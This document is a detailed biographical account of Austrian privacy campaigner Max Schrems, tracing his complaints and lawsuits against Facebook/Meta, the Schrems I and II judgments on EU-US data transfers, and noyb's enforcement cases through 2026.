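# Max Schrems: His Legal Career, from the Facebook Complaints to noyb's Cases against AI Companies

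## Law student against Facebook: Vienna, Santa Clara and the fight over his own data, 2011 to 2025

Maximilian Schrems, born in Salzburg in 1987, is an Austrian lawyer and privacy campaigner. His complaints against Facebook, whose parent company was renamed Meta in 2021, led the Court of Justice of the European Union (which interprets EU law and can annul EU decisions) to strike down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States. In 2017 he founded noyb, a Vienna non-profit that enforces European data protection law and since 2024 has also acted against AI companies. His career began while he was a student, with a narrower dispute over what Facebook stored about him, and it took him fourteen years to get a final judgment on that question.

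### The rules behind the dispute

European data protection law covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In *6 Ob 189/24y* (2025), the last judgment in Schrems' own suit, the Austrian Supreme Court followed the Court of Justice in reading the term broadly to include what a company infers about a person as well as what it collects. When Schrems started, the governing law was the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced on 25 May 2018.

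Under both texts an organisation needs a legal ground for every use of personal data. The ground can be the person's consent, or that the organisation needs to use the data to perform its contract with them. It can also be legitimate interest, which allows use without consent unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh the organisation's interest. The "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must show that it has a valid ground. A "processor" only handles data on a controller's behalf.

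People can check on all this through the right of access, which entitles them to a copy of the data an organisation holds on them, along with its sources, recipients and purposes. If the answer is unsatisfactory, they can complain to a data protection authority, an independent public body in each EU country. Complaints about Facebook went to Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner (the Irish DPC, a Commission since 2018) because a Dublin subsidiary ran the network everywhere outside the United States and Canada. Schrems put the share of Facebook users outside those two countries at 82 percent.

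### Santa Clara and a CD in the post

Schrems studied law at the University of Vienna and in 2011 published a German-language book on the law of private video surveillance, *Private Videoüberwachung*. He published a second book, *Kämpf um deine Daten* ("Fight for Your Data"), in 2014. Press reports in 2015 called him a doctoral student. In 2025 the Austrian Supreme Court referred to him as "Mag.", short for Magister, the ordinary Austrian law degree, and listed no doctorate. A Vienna attorney, Katharina Raabe-Stuppnig, represented him in his own suit.

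During his studies, Schrems spent a semester at Santa Clara University in Silicon Valley, where Ed Palmieri, a privacy lawyer at Facebook, spoke to his class. As Schrems recalled in a 2018 television interview, FRONTLINE's *Max Schrems*, the gist of the talk was that a company could do whatever it wanted in Europe because Europeans had laws but did not really enforce them. He was the only European in the room. He said that he asked few questions and that the outrage came mainly from other students. He had a term paper to write and chose Facebook as its subject, but he never handed it in, and the course is still marked incomplete.

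For the paper, Schrems needed to see what Facebook stored. Two friends in Europe sent access requests first, because he could not make one under European law from California. He sent his own when he came home. After some back and forth, Facebook sent each of them a PDF on a CD, one of which went to Australia before reaching Austria.

Schrems' file ran to more than 1,200 pages. He estimated that about a quarter of the data was material he had deleted, which Facebook had marked as deleted but kept. This included private messages, some of them conversations with a friend about her health. The file had a category for "Removed Friends". It also listed invitations he had declined, and because students in Vienna organised demonstrations through Facebook, it was a partial record of his politics. Under "Last Location", the company had stored its guess at where he had last been, although he had never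 shared his position with it. He published the file, with personal details blacked out, on europe-v-facebook.org, the website that gave his campaign its name.

The inferred location matters more for what came later than the deleted messages that made the headlines. A user can remember what he typed, but he can't know what a company has calculated about him unless the company discloses it. The central issue in the 2025 judgment was this kind of gap in what users know.

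### Twenty-two complaints and no decision

Schrems took the file to the Irish DPC in 2011. According to a press report shared by the privacy blogger Dissent (2011) in *Facebook faces complaints over data retention practices*, the group had filed 22 complaints by the end of September, and Facebook maintained that it complied with data protection laws around the world. Schrems told FRONTLINE that drafting the complaints had taken him "two nights with a bottle of wine".

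In one complaint, Schrems argued that Facebook's privacy policy was too vague for anyone to consent to. Another concerned the "Like" buttons on other companies' websites, which let Facebook see which pages a person visited. He also objected to "shadow profiles" of people who had never joined the network. According to Schrems, Facebook answered that somebody else had consented on their behalf.

Later events most clearly bore out Schrems's complaint about apps. Anyone who installed a Facebook app could give its developer, who could be anonymous, data on all their friends without the friends' knowledge. Facebook told Schrems at the time that this was legal and that it trusted developers. In 2018 it emerged that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on some 50 million users in this way.

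In February 2012 Richard Allan, Facebook's chief lobbyist in Europe, flew to Vienna with a colleague to go through the complaints with Schrems at the airport. The meeting lasted six hours according to press reports at the time, or almost seven as Schrems remembers it. Facebook had first wanted him to come to Ireland and meet a roomful of its lawyers. Schrems thought a small meeting would allow a more substantive discussion, and he hoped to resolve some of the points. He left believing that the company had no answer to most of them, though his is the only detailed account of the meeting.

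The Irish DPC audited Facebook's Irish company, and as a result Facebook deleted some data and, in 2012, switched off facial recognition for its European users. But the DPC never issued a formal decision on Schrems's complaints, so he had nothing to appeal against. He estimated that suing the regulator for inaction would cost a couple of million euros, and a crowdfunding campaign had raised about €70,000.

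Schrems has described the Irish DPC of those years as some 20 people above a small supermarket in Portarlington, none of them a lawyer or a technician. When the office stopped responding, he announced that he would telephone every hour. A few hours later, it texted him that it was no longer available to speak to him. He withdrew the complaints in 2014, writing on his website that the regulator had refused to make a decision for years and had denied him access to the files, the evidence and Facebook's counterarguments. A separate 2013 complaint about data transfers to the United States continued, and the crowdfunded money went towards it.

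### 25,000 users and one consumer

On 1 August 2014 Schrems sued Facebook's Irish subsidiary in Vienna. A civil court cannot leave a case undecided forever, and EU rules on jurisdiction allow consumers to sue a foreign company in their home courts. Schrems tried to extend this right to claims that other users assigned to him through a website, fbclaim.com, so that he could sue as the owner of them all. So many users signed up that he had to cap the number at 25,000 within six days. At €500 each, the claims came to €12.5 million. A German litigation funder, ROLAND ProzessFinanz, paid the costs, and any award was to go to the participants.

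Facebook replied that Schrems was not a consumer because he had built a public career on his cases against the company and so had a commercial interest in them. The Vienna regional court agreed and dismissed the suit on 1 July 2015; the judge remarked that the media attention could help his future career. In October the Higher Regional Court reversed that ruling on his own claims but would not let him bring the others. The Supreme Court then put both questions to the Court of Justice, in the first of two references in the case.

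The EU Court of Justice ruled in January 2018 that a person who uses Facebook privately remains a consumer even if he publishes books, gives lectures and raises money on the subject. But it also held that consumers can sue in their home courts only over their own contracts, not over claims that other people have assigned to them. Facebook therefore lost the argument about motive but got most of what it wanted, because the sum at stake fell from €12.5 million to €500.

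### Consent or contract

The GDPR was in force by the time the Vienna court reached the substance of the case, and the main question had become which legal ground Facebook could rely on for personalised advertising. Facebook relied chiefly on its contract with the user. The terms of use described a personalised service, including advertising, so Facebook argued that processing the user's data was necessary to provide that service.

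Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given and specific, and a person can withdraw it, whereas a contract term binds a Facebook user until they delete their account. noyb (2020) called Facebook's reliance on a contract a scam to escape the rules on consent. It cited a survey by the Austrian Gallup Institute in which 64 percent of users understood the declaration they had clicked on as consent under the GDPR, and no more than 2.5 percent saw it as a contract with the duties Facebook described.

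The lower courts nevertheless sided with Facebook on this point, the regional court in June 2020 and the Higher Regional Court that December. The appeal judges treated the agreement as a type of contract that Austrian law does not expressly regulate, in which the user pays no money and in return tolerates the company's use of his data. They found this model neither immoral nor unusual. They also thought any reader with an average attention span could understand it from the terms, which is hard to reconcile with the Gallup figures. Both courts did find that Facebook had failed to answer Schrems' access request properly, and awarded him the €500.

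In June 2021 the Supreme Court confirmed the €500 award and rejected Schrems' argument that he was the controller of his profile and Facebook only a processor bound by his instructions. It sent four questions on the rest of the case to the Court of Justice. Two became unnecessary in July 2023, when the Court of Justice ruled on the same business model in a German competition case, *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*. It answered the other two in October 2024. It held that a social network may not pool all the data it has on a person for advertising without limits on time or type of data. It also held that a person who mentions his sexual orientation in public, as Schrems had at a panel discussion, does not by doing so permit a company to process other data about his orientation.

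### The judgment of 26 November 2025

The Austrian Supreme Court's final ruling, made public on 18 December, reversed the lower courts on advertising. A company can rely on its contract with a user to process data only where the processing is objectively indispensable to a main part of what the user is to receive. The court reasoned that personalised advertising fails this test because it is a service Meta provides to advertisers. It funds the network and spares users a fee, but that concerns how users pay, and the network can run without it. The court also rejected legitimate interest as a basis, since users of a free network cannot reasonably expect the operator to tailor advertising to them without asking.

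The second prohibition concerns data that Meta receives when Schrems visits other companies' websites, through embedded features such as the "Like" button. Meta said it was only a processor for some of this data, but the court held that it was a controller because it stored the data and used it for its own purposes. Some of the sites dealt with health, party politics or sexual orientation. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing data on these subjects outside a short list of exceptions, which does not include necessity for a contract. Meta pointed out that its systems did not distinguish sensitive data from the rest, but because it processed all the data together, the stricter rule applied to all of it. Meta may use such data only if Schrems has opted in beforehand, or where it needs technical data simply to display the page.

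On access, the trial court had found that Meta's online tools contained only the data that the company considered "relevant and interesting for the user". Schrems had opened 54 links, each leading to more, and still lacked a complete answer. One downloadable list named third parties that had sent Meta information about him, but not what each had sent, so he could not judge whether each transfer was lawful. The court gave Meta fourteen days to provide all his data in writing, including why it was processed, who received it, and the origin of anything Meta had not collected from him.

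Meta argued that the access request was "just a game" for Schrems. The judges replied that a person need not justify an access request and that an ulterior purpose would not defeat it. Meta also called his behaviour excessive because he had clicked "quickly and repeatedly" on the button explaining why he was seeing an advertisement. The judges answered that fast clicking does not make an access request excessive. Finally, Meta appealed to restrictions in Irish and Austrian law but never named the provisions.

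noyb's *Austrian Supreme Court* (2025) summed this up as a rejection of all Meta's claims of "trade secrets or other limitations", a line that AFP's *Austria rules against Meta in marathon online privacy case* (2025) repeated. Trade secrets do not appear in the court's reasons, however. The judges dismissed a general appeal to the rights of others, on the ground that Meta had withheld data because it thought them irrelevant and not because it had weighed anyone's rights item by item. A company that did the weighing properly might still be able to hold something back.

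The final order grants four of Schrems' twelve claims: the two prohibitions, access and the €500. Two requests for declarations that he had never validly consented failed because Austrian procedure does not allow a court to declare the legal character of a statement in isolation. The judges also found a broad ban on using third-party data too vague to enforce. noyb puts the litigation costs so far at more than €200,000, and Schrems concluded that for an average person a GDPR lawsuit "takes a decade and is ruinous".

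According to heise online's *Austria's highest court prohibits Meta Platforms' business model*, the damages stayed at €500 because Schrems had asked for no more, probably to limit legal costs, which rise with the amount in dispute. The orders protect only him, although other users can cite the reasoning. They are based on the facts as of 2020. Since November 2023, Meta has offered European users a choice between accepting personalised advertising and paying for a subscription, which the court expressly did not consider.

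A Meta spokesperson said the case concerned practices from over a decade ago, according to a Reuters report on bbc.bm. The spokesperson also pointed to more than €8 billion in privacy investments and disputed the findings on third-party data. The company said it no longer used sensitive data to personalise advertising. "Over a decade" fits the date of the lawsuit better than its substance, since the court examined terms of use from 2018 and 2019.

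Meta had until 31 December 2025 to hand over the data. What it gave Schrems by then does not appear to be public. The underlying issue was still in dispute in 2026. The Law Society of Ireland's *Meta's challenge to DPC draft decision fails* (2026) reported that in May the Irish High Court rejected Meta's challenge to a draft decision of the Irish DPC that would fine the company up to €430 million. The DPC's inquiry began with another user's 2018 complaint that Facebook would not show him the data it held on him in Hive, an internal data warehouse.

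## The two judgments on sending data to the United States, 2013 to 2026

When Schrems withdrew his 22 complaints from 2011, he kept a later one about what happens to Facebook data once it leaves Europe. Facebook's Dublin subsidiary sends some or all of its European users' data to servers in the United States. Under the 1995 Directive, and now under the GDPR, a company may send personal data out of the EU only if the data remains adequately protected. Without this rule, a company could escape the European rules by moving its servers.

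Companies mostly use one of two routes to send personal data outside the EU. The first is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission (the EU's executive) finds that a country protects personal data well enough for data to go there freely. Without such a decision, a company can sign standard contractual clauses, terms approved by the Commission in which the recipient abroad promises to protect the data. There are also exceptions for transfers that a person has agreed to or that a contract requires, such as a hotel booking in New York.

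Safe Harbor, which the Commission adopted in July 2000, was an unusual adequacy decision. It covered only companies that publicly committed to privacy principles issued by the US Department of Commerce, and did not declare US law as a whole adequate. Companies certified their own compliance, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could act against those that broke their commitments. By September 2013, 3,246 companies had signed up, including Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Apple. Companies could set the principles aside wherever US law or national security required it.

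### Snowden and a "frivolous" complaint

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing classified files that Edward Snowden had taken while working for a contractor of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Some of the files described PRISM, a programme for obtaining data from large internet companies, including Facebook. Under PRISM, the NSA gives a company "selectors", such as email addresses, and the company must hand over all communications to and from them. Facebook denied that it gave the government direct access to its servers.

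On 25 June Schrems asked the Irish DPC to stop Facebook from sending his data to the United States, since US law did not protect it from this surveillance. Billy Hawkes, the Commissioner at the time, refused to investigate because he saw no evidence that the NSA had looked at Schrems' data and considered himself bound by the European Commission's finding that Safe Harbor was adequate. He formally rejected the complaint as "frivolous and vexatious", a phrase from the Irish Data Protection Acts. Irish courts read it as "futile, misconceived or hopeless", not as silly, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals.

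Schrems took the refusal to the Irish High Court, where Mr Justice Hogan agreed with much of his case in *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2014). Hogan held that Schrems needed only reason to believe that security agencies could routinely access his data on a mass scale, not proof that anyone had read it. Under Irish constitutional law alone, Hawkes would have had to investigate. But EU law took precedence, and Hogan found that Hawkes had followed it exactly. Schrems' real objection was to Safe Harbor itself, although he had not formally challenged it. Hogan therefore asked the Court of Justice whether the Commission's finding bound a national regulator absolutely, or whether the regulator could consider evidence that had emerged since 2000.

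### The hearing of March 2015

At the hearing in Luxembourg on 24 March 2015, counsel for the Irish DPC argued that a national regulator cannot strike down a Commission decision, and that a negotiated compromise with Washington was a matter for diplomacy. According to The Irish Times' *Austrian student's 'case of great principle'*, he added that Schrems had not been harmed, since the NSA "isn't currently interested in the essays of law students in Austria". Schrems' barrister replied that the breach of privacy was itself the harm.

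The legal dispute centred on the word "adequate". Ireland and the Commission both said that it meant less than "equivalent", and Ireland argued that the EU could not impose its own standards on other countries. The Commission's position was weak because it had itself reported in November 2013 that every company involved in PRISM appeared to be certified under Safe Harbor, and that Europeans had no legal means of challenging the surveillance. But it had left Safe Harbor in force, partly because revoking it would hurt the companies that used it. *Do Facebook and the USA violate EU data protection law?* (McGarr, 2015) is the best record of the hearing. It consists of rough notes by a solicitor for Digital Rights Ireland, a civil liberties group that had joined the case on Schrems' side. In the notes, the Commission's lawyer, Bernhard Schima, concedes that the Commission could not call all transfers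 under Safe Harbor adequately protected, and asks the judges to leave it some discretion while talks with the US continued.

Yves Bot, the Advocate General (who gives the Court an independent opinion before it rules), asked what a Facebook user could do if the Commission failed to act. "You might consider closing your Facebook account," Schima said. Bot replied that he had anticipated the problem and never opened one.

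### Schrems I: the judgment of 6 October 2015

In *Maximillian Schrems v Data Protection Commissioner* (2015), usually called Schrems I, the Court of Justice of the European Union began by ruling that regulators must examine "with all due diligence" a person's complaint that a country is unsafe for their data. This applies even if the European Commission has found the country's data protection adequate. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees that an independent authority supervises data protection, and a Commission decision cannot take that power away because it ranks below the Charter.

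But a regulator cannot set the Commission's decision aside. Only the Court of Justice can annul an EU act, since otherwise the same decision might be valid in one member state and void in another. The judges therefore held that a regulator that finds a complaint justified must be able to go to a national court, which must refer the question to the Court of Justice if it shares the regulator's doubts. Schrems II later began this way. If the regulator rejects the complaint, the person who made it can go to court instead, as Schrems did in 2013.

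The Court then settled what "adequate" means. Another country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's in practice, though its laws need not be the same. The Commission must also check whether its finding still holds, both periodically and whenever evidence casts doubt on it.

Safe Harbor failed this test because of US authorities' access to data. Its principles bound companies but not US public authorities, and companies had to disregard the principles when these conflicted with national security requirements. The Commission had not identified any US rules that limited this access. The judges added that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications compromises the essence of the right to private life.

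Safe Harbour also failed to provide adequate legal remedies. The FTC and private arbitrators could deal with a company that broke its promises, but Europeans had no way to pursue a complaint against the US government. The Court held that a law violates the essence of the right to a court if it gives people no legal means to see, correct or delete data about themselves. It also struck down a clause limiting when national regulators could suspend transfers, because the Commission had no power to impose such limits.

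The judges annulled Safe Harbor because the Commission had never shown that US law was adequate. They did not make a full finding of their own that it was inadequate, so the Commission was free to try again with better evidence.

Two weeks later the Irish High Court quashed Hawkes' refusal. Schrems' counsel worried that the investigation would be "long-fingered", an Irish expression for postponed, and counsel for the Irish DPC said it would not be. The final decision on Facebook's transfers came in May 2023.

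### Why the case went on

Facebook continued its transfers after Safe Harbor ended. The company told the Irish DPC that it sent much of its data under standard contractual clauses, so Schrems rewrote his complaint in December 2015. He argued that the DPC should suspend the transfers because the clauses bound Facebook but no contract could bind the NSA.

Helen Dixon, who had succeeded Hawkes in 2014, provisionally agreed in May 2016 that US law gave Europeans no proper remedy. She thought this called into question the clauses themselves, which thousands of other companies also used. She could not annul them, so she followed the route laid down in Schrems I and went to the Irish High Court. She named Facebook and Schrems as defendants because they were the two sides of the complaint, but she sought nothing from either and only wanted the court to refer the question of the clauses' validity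 to the EU's Court of Justice. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *Top EU court says 'Privacy Shield' is invalid* (2020), her office also wanted a "decisive statement" on Privacy Shield, the adequacy decision that replaced Safe Harbor in July 2016.

Schrems therefore defended the clauses, as Facebook did, but for a different reason. He said that they already allowed a regulator to halt one company's transfers, so Dixon could have acted on her own. Facebook argued that there were no grounds to halt transfers, because the Commission's finding in Privacy Shield that US law was adequate also bound the regulator when a company used the clauses. This argument helped bring Privacy Shield itself before the Court. Facebook then tried to have the reference withdrawn, and lost in the Irish Supreme Court in May 2019.

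### Schrems II: the judgment of 16 July 2020

Under Privacy Shield, companies again certified their own compliance, but this time the Commission had examined US surveillance law and obtained written assurances from the US government. The Court of Justice of the European Union could therefore assess that law itself in *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (2020), which it had avoided doing in 2015.

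PRISM rests on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the US government obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. A special court approves the programme once a year but does not decide whether a particular person is a proper target. The Court of Justice found that Section 702 set no limits on the power it gave the agencies and offered no guarantees to the foreigners it covered. Executive Order 12333 also allowed the NSA to tap undersea cables and collect data on its way to the United States, without court supervision. A 2014 presidential directive required the agencies to respect foreigners' privacy but gave foreigners no rights they could enforce in court. The Court therefore concluded that the surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary, which is the limit set by the Charter.

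The US had created an Ombudsperson to receive Europeans' complaints about surveillance, but the judges did not accept this as a substitute for a court. The Ombudsperson was a senior State Department official who reported to the Secretary of State, had no special protection against dismissal, and could not issue orders that bound the intelligence agencies. The Court struck down Privacy Shield with immediate effect. It refused a transition period because the GDPR's exceptions would still cover necessary transfers.

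The Court upheld the standard contractual clauses. It held that the clauses can be valid even though they cannot bind a foreign government, as long as they provide a way to stop transfers when protection fails. Before sending any data, the exporter must check, if necessary with the recipient's help, whether the law of the destination country allows the recipient to comply with the clauses. A recipient that can no longer comply must tell the exporter, which must then suspend the transfers or end the contract. If the exporter continues the transfers anyway, the data protection authority must intervene.

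The Irish DPC welcomed the judgment as an endorsement of its concerns about US law. But the Court had largely adopted Schrems' position on the clauses, and it sent the decision about Facebook back to the DPC, which had hoped to leave it to others.

### Trade and the double standard

Facebook at first said only that it was studying the ruling. In August 2020 the Irish DPC opened a new inquiry and sent the company a preliminary decision that its transfers should stop. On 9 September Nick Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, warned publicly that without a secure legal basis for transfers, a German start-up might have to give up its American cloud provider and a French retailer its call centre in Morocco, in the middle of a pandemic recession. In an affidavit to the Irish High Court, Facebook said it was unclear how it could go on offering Facebook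 and Instagram in Europe.

Schrems usually replies that necessary transfers remain lawful. A European can still email an American or book a flight to Boston, but outsourcing the processing of European data to American firms for convenience becomes difficult. This answers the more alarming predictions, but not Clegg's example of the start-up, which outsources in this way. Such companies would be harmed, and defending the restrictions means arguing that a fundamental right justifies that harm. Its size is hard to estimate because transfers on this scale have never stopped.

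A second objection is that the Court held American agencies to a European ideal that the EU does not require its own agencies to meet. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, several of which run large surveillance programmes. Peter Swire, an American law professor who gave expert evidence for Facebook in the Irish case, argued that US law had firmer safeguards than the laws of many EU countries.

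The Court partly answered this in October 2020. In cases about British, French and Belgian law, it held that the Charter also applies when a member state orders telecoms companies to hand over or store everyone's data for national security. But EU law does not apply when a European agency intercepts communications without requiring a company to help. Such surveillance is subject only to national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights, whose court in Strasbourg accepts bulk interception if the safeguards are strong enough. The double standard therefore exists, but it is narrower than critics suggest, because PRISM works through companies, and the Court applies much the same test to the US and to member states in such cases. Schrems responded that the US should give foreigners solid privacy rights, since the EU would not change its fundamental rights to suit the NSA.

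### The fine and the third agreement

Facebook challenged the new Irish inquiry in court and lost in May 2021. Both the inquiry and Schrems' old complaint could then proceed, according to *Facebook Privacy* by EPIC, an American privacy group that took part in Schrems II. In May 2023 the Irish DPC found that the clauses and Meta's extra safeguards did not make up for the weaknesses of US law. It fined Meta €1.2 billion, then the largest GDPR penalty, and gave it five months to suspend transfers. The Irish DPC had not wanted to impose a fine, but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, overruled it. Meta called the fine unjustified, said that thousands of companies relied on the same clauses, and announced an appeal.

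The deadline never took effect in practice, because on 10 July 2023 the Commission adopted a third adequacy decision, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which allowed Meta to keep sending data to the United States. The framework relies on an executive order by President Biden that limits surveillance to what is "necessary" and "proportionate" and creates a Data Protection Review Court for complaints from Europeans.

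Schrems called the new agreement largely a copy of the old ones. Section 702 had not changed, and he said the US government did not understand "proportionate" as the Court of Justice does. The review court, despite its name, was part of the US Justice Department, and people who complained would never learn whether they had been under surveillance. Schrems expected the Court of Justice to annul the agreement. One day after its adoption, Etienne Wery, a technology lawyer in Brussels and Paris, argued in *Voici pourquoi le mécanisme de transfert des données vers les USA sera probablement annulé* (Wery, 2023) that the Court would probably do so.

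Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, went to court before Schrems did. He brought a direct action for annulment, which starts in the EU's General Court, the tier below the Court of Justice. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). It found the review court independent enough because the US Attorney General can remove its judges only for cause and may not interfere in their work. It also held that Schrems II does not require a judge to approve bulk collection in advance, as long as judicial review is available afterwards.

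Latombe's defeat is limited evidence of how the framework will fare in future, because the General Court assessed the situation as it stood in July 2023, before President Trump returned to office. In Schrems I, by contrast, the Court of Justice had considered later events. Schrems called Latombe's challenge rather narrow and thought a broader one would succeed. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice.

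### After *Trump v. Slaughter*

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss an FTC commissioner without cause. EU law requires independent supervision of data protection, and the FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, as it did under Safe Harbor. In noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026), Schrems called on the Commission to withdraw the adequacy decision in an orderly way. noyb counted 259 references to the FTC in that decision. It also argued that the review court's independence was no more secure, because it rests on an executive order that the president can change at any time.

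The EDPB asked the Commission in July to review the framework. Its chair pointed out that the text expressly relies on limits to the president's power to dismiss commissioners. Duball's (2026) *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* reports that officials on both sides rejected the alarm at a conference in November. Alex Greenstein, who runs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, said that the FTC was still able and obliged to enforce companies' commitments, and that few complaints reached that stage. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework, not government access, and did not affect other tools such as the standard contractual clauses.

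Klingvall's distinction matters because the Court of Justice struck down both earlier agreements over government access. But in Schrems I the Court also said that self-certification is only as reliable as the supervision behind it, which gives Schrems an argument on the commercial side. The clauses are unaffected only while the dispute is about the FTC. If the Court of Justice rejected the review court, companies using the clauses would also be in difficulty, because Schrems II requires them to consider US surveillance law.

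In July 2026 Schrems announced a new legal challenge, and Rath (2026), in *Datentransfers in die USA*, advised European companies to start thinking about alternatives to American clouds. In August Schrems said his lawyers were drafting the challenge. By 19 November he had not filed it, and the Court of Justice had not ruled on Latombe's appeal. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part in the framework at that time.

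## Founding noyb and turning complaints into a system, 2017 to 2026

By 2017 Schrems had been bringing cases in his own name for six years. The Irish DPC had never decided his first 22 complaints, and in January 2018 the Court of Justice barred him from suing in Vienna over other users' claims. The GDPR, which was about to take effect, offered a better route. Under Article 80, a person can authorise a non-profit to complain to a data protection authority or go to court for them. Member states may also let such organisations act without authorisation. An organisation with paid lawyers can keep a case going for years, which few individuals can afford.

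### An organisation instead of one complainant

Schrems had long wanted a privacy group that worked like a consumer association and took large companies to court on behalf of their users. He founded it with Christof Tschohl, a lawyer who had successfully challenged Austria's data retention law, and Petra Leupold of the Austrian consumer association VKI. The group entered the Austrian register of associations on 12 June 2017 as the European Center for Digital Rights. Its short name, noyb, comes from "none of your business". In late November it asked the public for €250,000 a year and raised about €60,000 in the first 24 hours. It reached the target and started work in 2018.

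In January 2018 Schrems told The Register that in the long run noyb "should absolutely not be Max's personal NGO", and that he did not want to bring cases for the rest of his life. According to noyb's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), he still holds its main posts: honorary chairman of the three-member board, managing director and head of the legal team. He takes no pay as chairman or managing director. A general assembly appoints the board. Its members are 17 individuals and four institutions, including the City of Vienna and the Austrian Chamber of Labour.

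In 2025 noyb's income was €1.56 million, about three quarters of it from supporting members and individual donors. Another €327,000 came from the Austrian social affairs ministry, foundations and other funders, and €8,000 came from sponsors. Staff costs made up four fifths of its spending. noyb receives no share of the fines that result from its complaints, because the fines go to the country whose authority imposes them.

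### Test cases and mass complaints

noyb brings some cases to get a ruling on a disputed point of law. It brings others to make authorities enforce rules that are already clear. Its first complaints, filed on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect, were test cases against Google, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Users had to accept new terms or stop using the service. noyb called this "forced consent" and argued that it was not freely given.

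The French authority, the CNIL, fined Google €50 million in January 2019 after complaints from noyb and the French group La Quadrature du Net. The CNIL could act alone because it found that Google's Irish office did not yet make the decisions about the data in question. The three cases against Facebook's services took four years longer.

In January 2019 noyb filed eight complaints against streaming providers, including Netflix, Spotify, YouTube, Amazon and Apple Music, for failing to answer access requests properly. Although the law was clear, the authorities took years to decide. Sweden fined Spotify 58 million kronor (about €5 million) in June 2023, after noyb had sued the Swedish authority for inaction. The Dutch authority fined Netflix €4.75 million in December 2024 for explaining too little about how it used data, but did not address noyb's complaint that the copy of the data was incomplete.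 In August 2025 the Austrian authority ordered YouTube to answer a request made more than six years earlier.

noyb also began filing complaints in bulk. A month after Schrems II, in August 2020, it filed 101 complaints against European websites that used Google Analytics or Facebook Connect and so sent visitors' data to the United States. The Austrian authority found in January 2022 that one site's use of Google Analytics broke the GDPR, and the French authority reached the same view a few weeks later. The first fines on this point came from Sweden in July 2023: 12 million kronor for the telecoms company Tele2 and 300,000 for the retailer CDON.

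noyb wrote software that checked thousands of websites for cookie banners designed to steer visitors towards accepting. On 10 August 2021 it filed 422 complaints based on the results. The EDPB set up task forces for both batches of complaints to coordinate how national authorities handled them.

### How a complaint crosses borders

A user can complain to the authority in their own country about a company based in another EU country. But the authority in the country of the company's EU headquarters, called the lead authority, investigates and drafts the decision. It sends the draft to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead authority rejects their objections, the EDPB settles the dispute by a binding vote, which the lead authority must follow in its final decision.

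The 2018 complaint against Facebook went through all of these stages. The Austrian authority passed it to the Irish DPC, which in 2021 circulated a draft accepting Facebook's argument that its contract with users allowed personalised advertising. Other authorities objected, and in December 2022 the EDPB overruled the draft. The following month the Irish DPC fined Meta a total of €395 million in the Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp cases.

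The EDPB had also told the Irish DPC to investigate Facebook's use of sensitive data, which the original inquiry had left out. The Irish DPC sued the EDPB, arguing that the board had overstepped its powers. On 29 January 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed the claim, and that ruling is final. By then, more than six and a half years after the complaint, part of it still needed investigating. noyb reports no result so far.

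In the Facebook case, most of the delay came before the other authorities saw a draft decision. The GDPR sets deadlines for objections and for the EDPB's vote, but none for the lead authority's investigation. Anyone who wants to sue a lead authority for inaction must do so in that authority's country, and Schrems had found suing in Ireland too expensive.

Purely national cases can stall as well. In August 2021 noyb complained about two German news sites, faz.net and t-online.de, where readers had to accept tracking or pay for a subscription. Almost four years later, neither of the responsible state authorities had ruled on the complaints. The North Rhine-Westphalia authority had written in a 12-page decision that it could not rule yet. The complainant sued both authorities in 2025.

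### Grindr and Xandr, 2020 to 2026

The Norwegian complaints about the gay dating app Grindr show how long a case can take when no authority in another country leads it. Norway is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. On 14 January 2020 the Norwegian Consumer Council, working with noyb, filed complaints against Grindr and five advertising companies on behalf of a Norwegian user, under Article 80 of the GDPR. In the second half of 2019, a security firm had recorded the data the app sent out.

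One of the companies was Xandr, then called AppNexus, which ran automated auctions for advertising space. When a user opened Grindr, the app sent information about them to Xandr, which passed it to potential advertisers so they could bid to show the user an advertisement. The information included the user's IP address, an advertising ID that identifies the phone, and the fact that they were using Grindr.

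The Norwegian authority dealt with Grindr first. It announced a fine of 100 million kroner in January 2021 but later reduced it to 65 million, because Grindr's revenue was lower than the authority had assumed and the company had improved its consent system. Grindr lost every appeal. The most recent ended in October 2025, according to the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Grindr loses appeal* (2025).

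The authority decided the Xandr case on 2 October 2026 and announced a fine of 92 million kroner (about €8.5 million) ten days later. Rijo (2026) describes the 54-page decision in *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*. Xandr had argued that it only followed Grindr's instructions and that obtaining consent was Grindr's job. The authority replied that Xandr made its own decisions about the data and profited from them, so it had to check for itself that the consent was valid. It also held that the fact that someone uses Grindr is data about their sexual orientation, which needs explicit consent. While it knew it was under investigation, Xandr had deleted records of how it handled the data.

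The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of annual turnover, whichever is higher. The authority used Xandr's own turnover, which set the limit at €20 million. Using the turnover of Microsoft, which bought Xandr in June 2022, would have raised the limit to billions. noyb's *Privacy win* called the decision "a major blow" to the online advertising industry. The size of the fine hardly supports that description, but the reasoning could, because other advertising companies also rely on consent that apps or websites collect for them. Xandr had three weeks to appeal, according to Chen's *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million* (2026).

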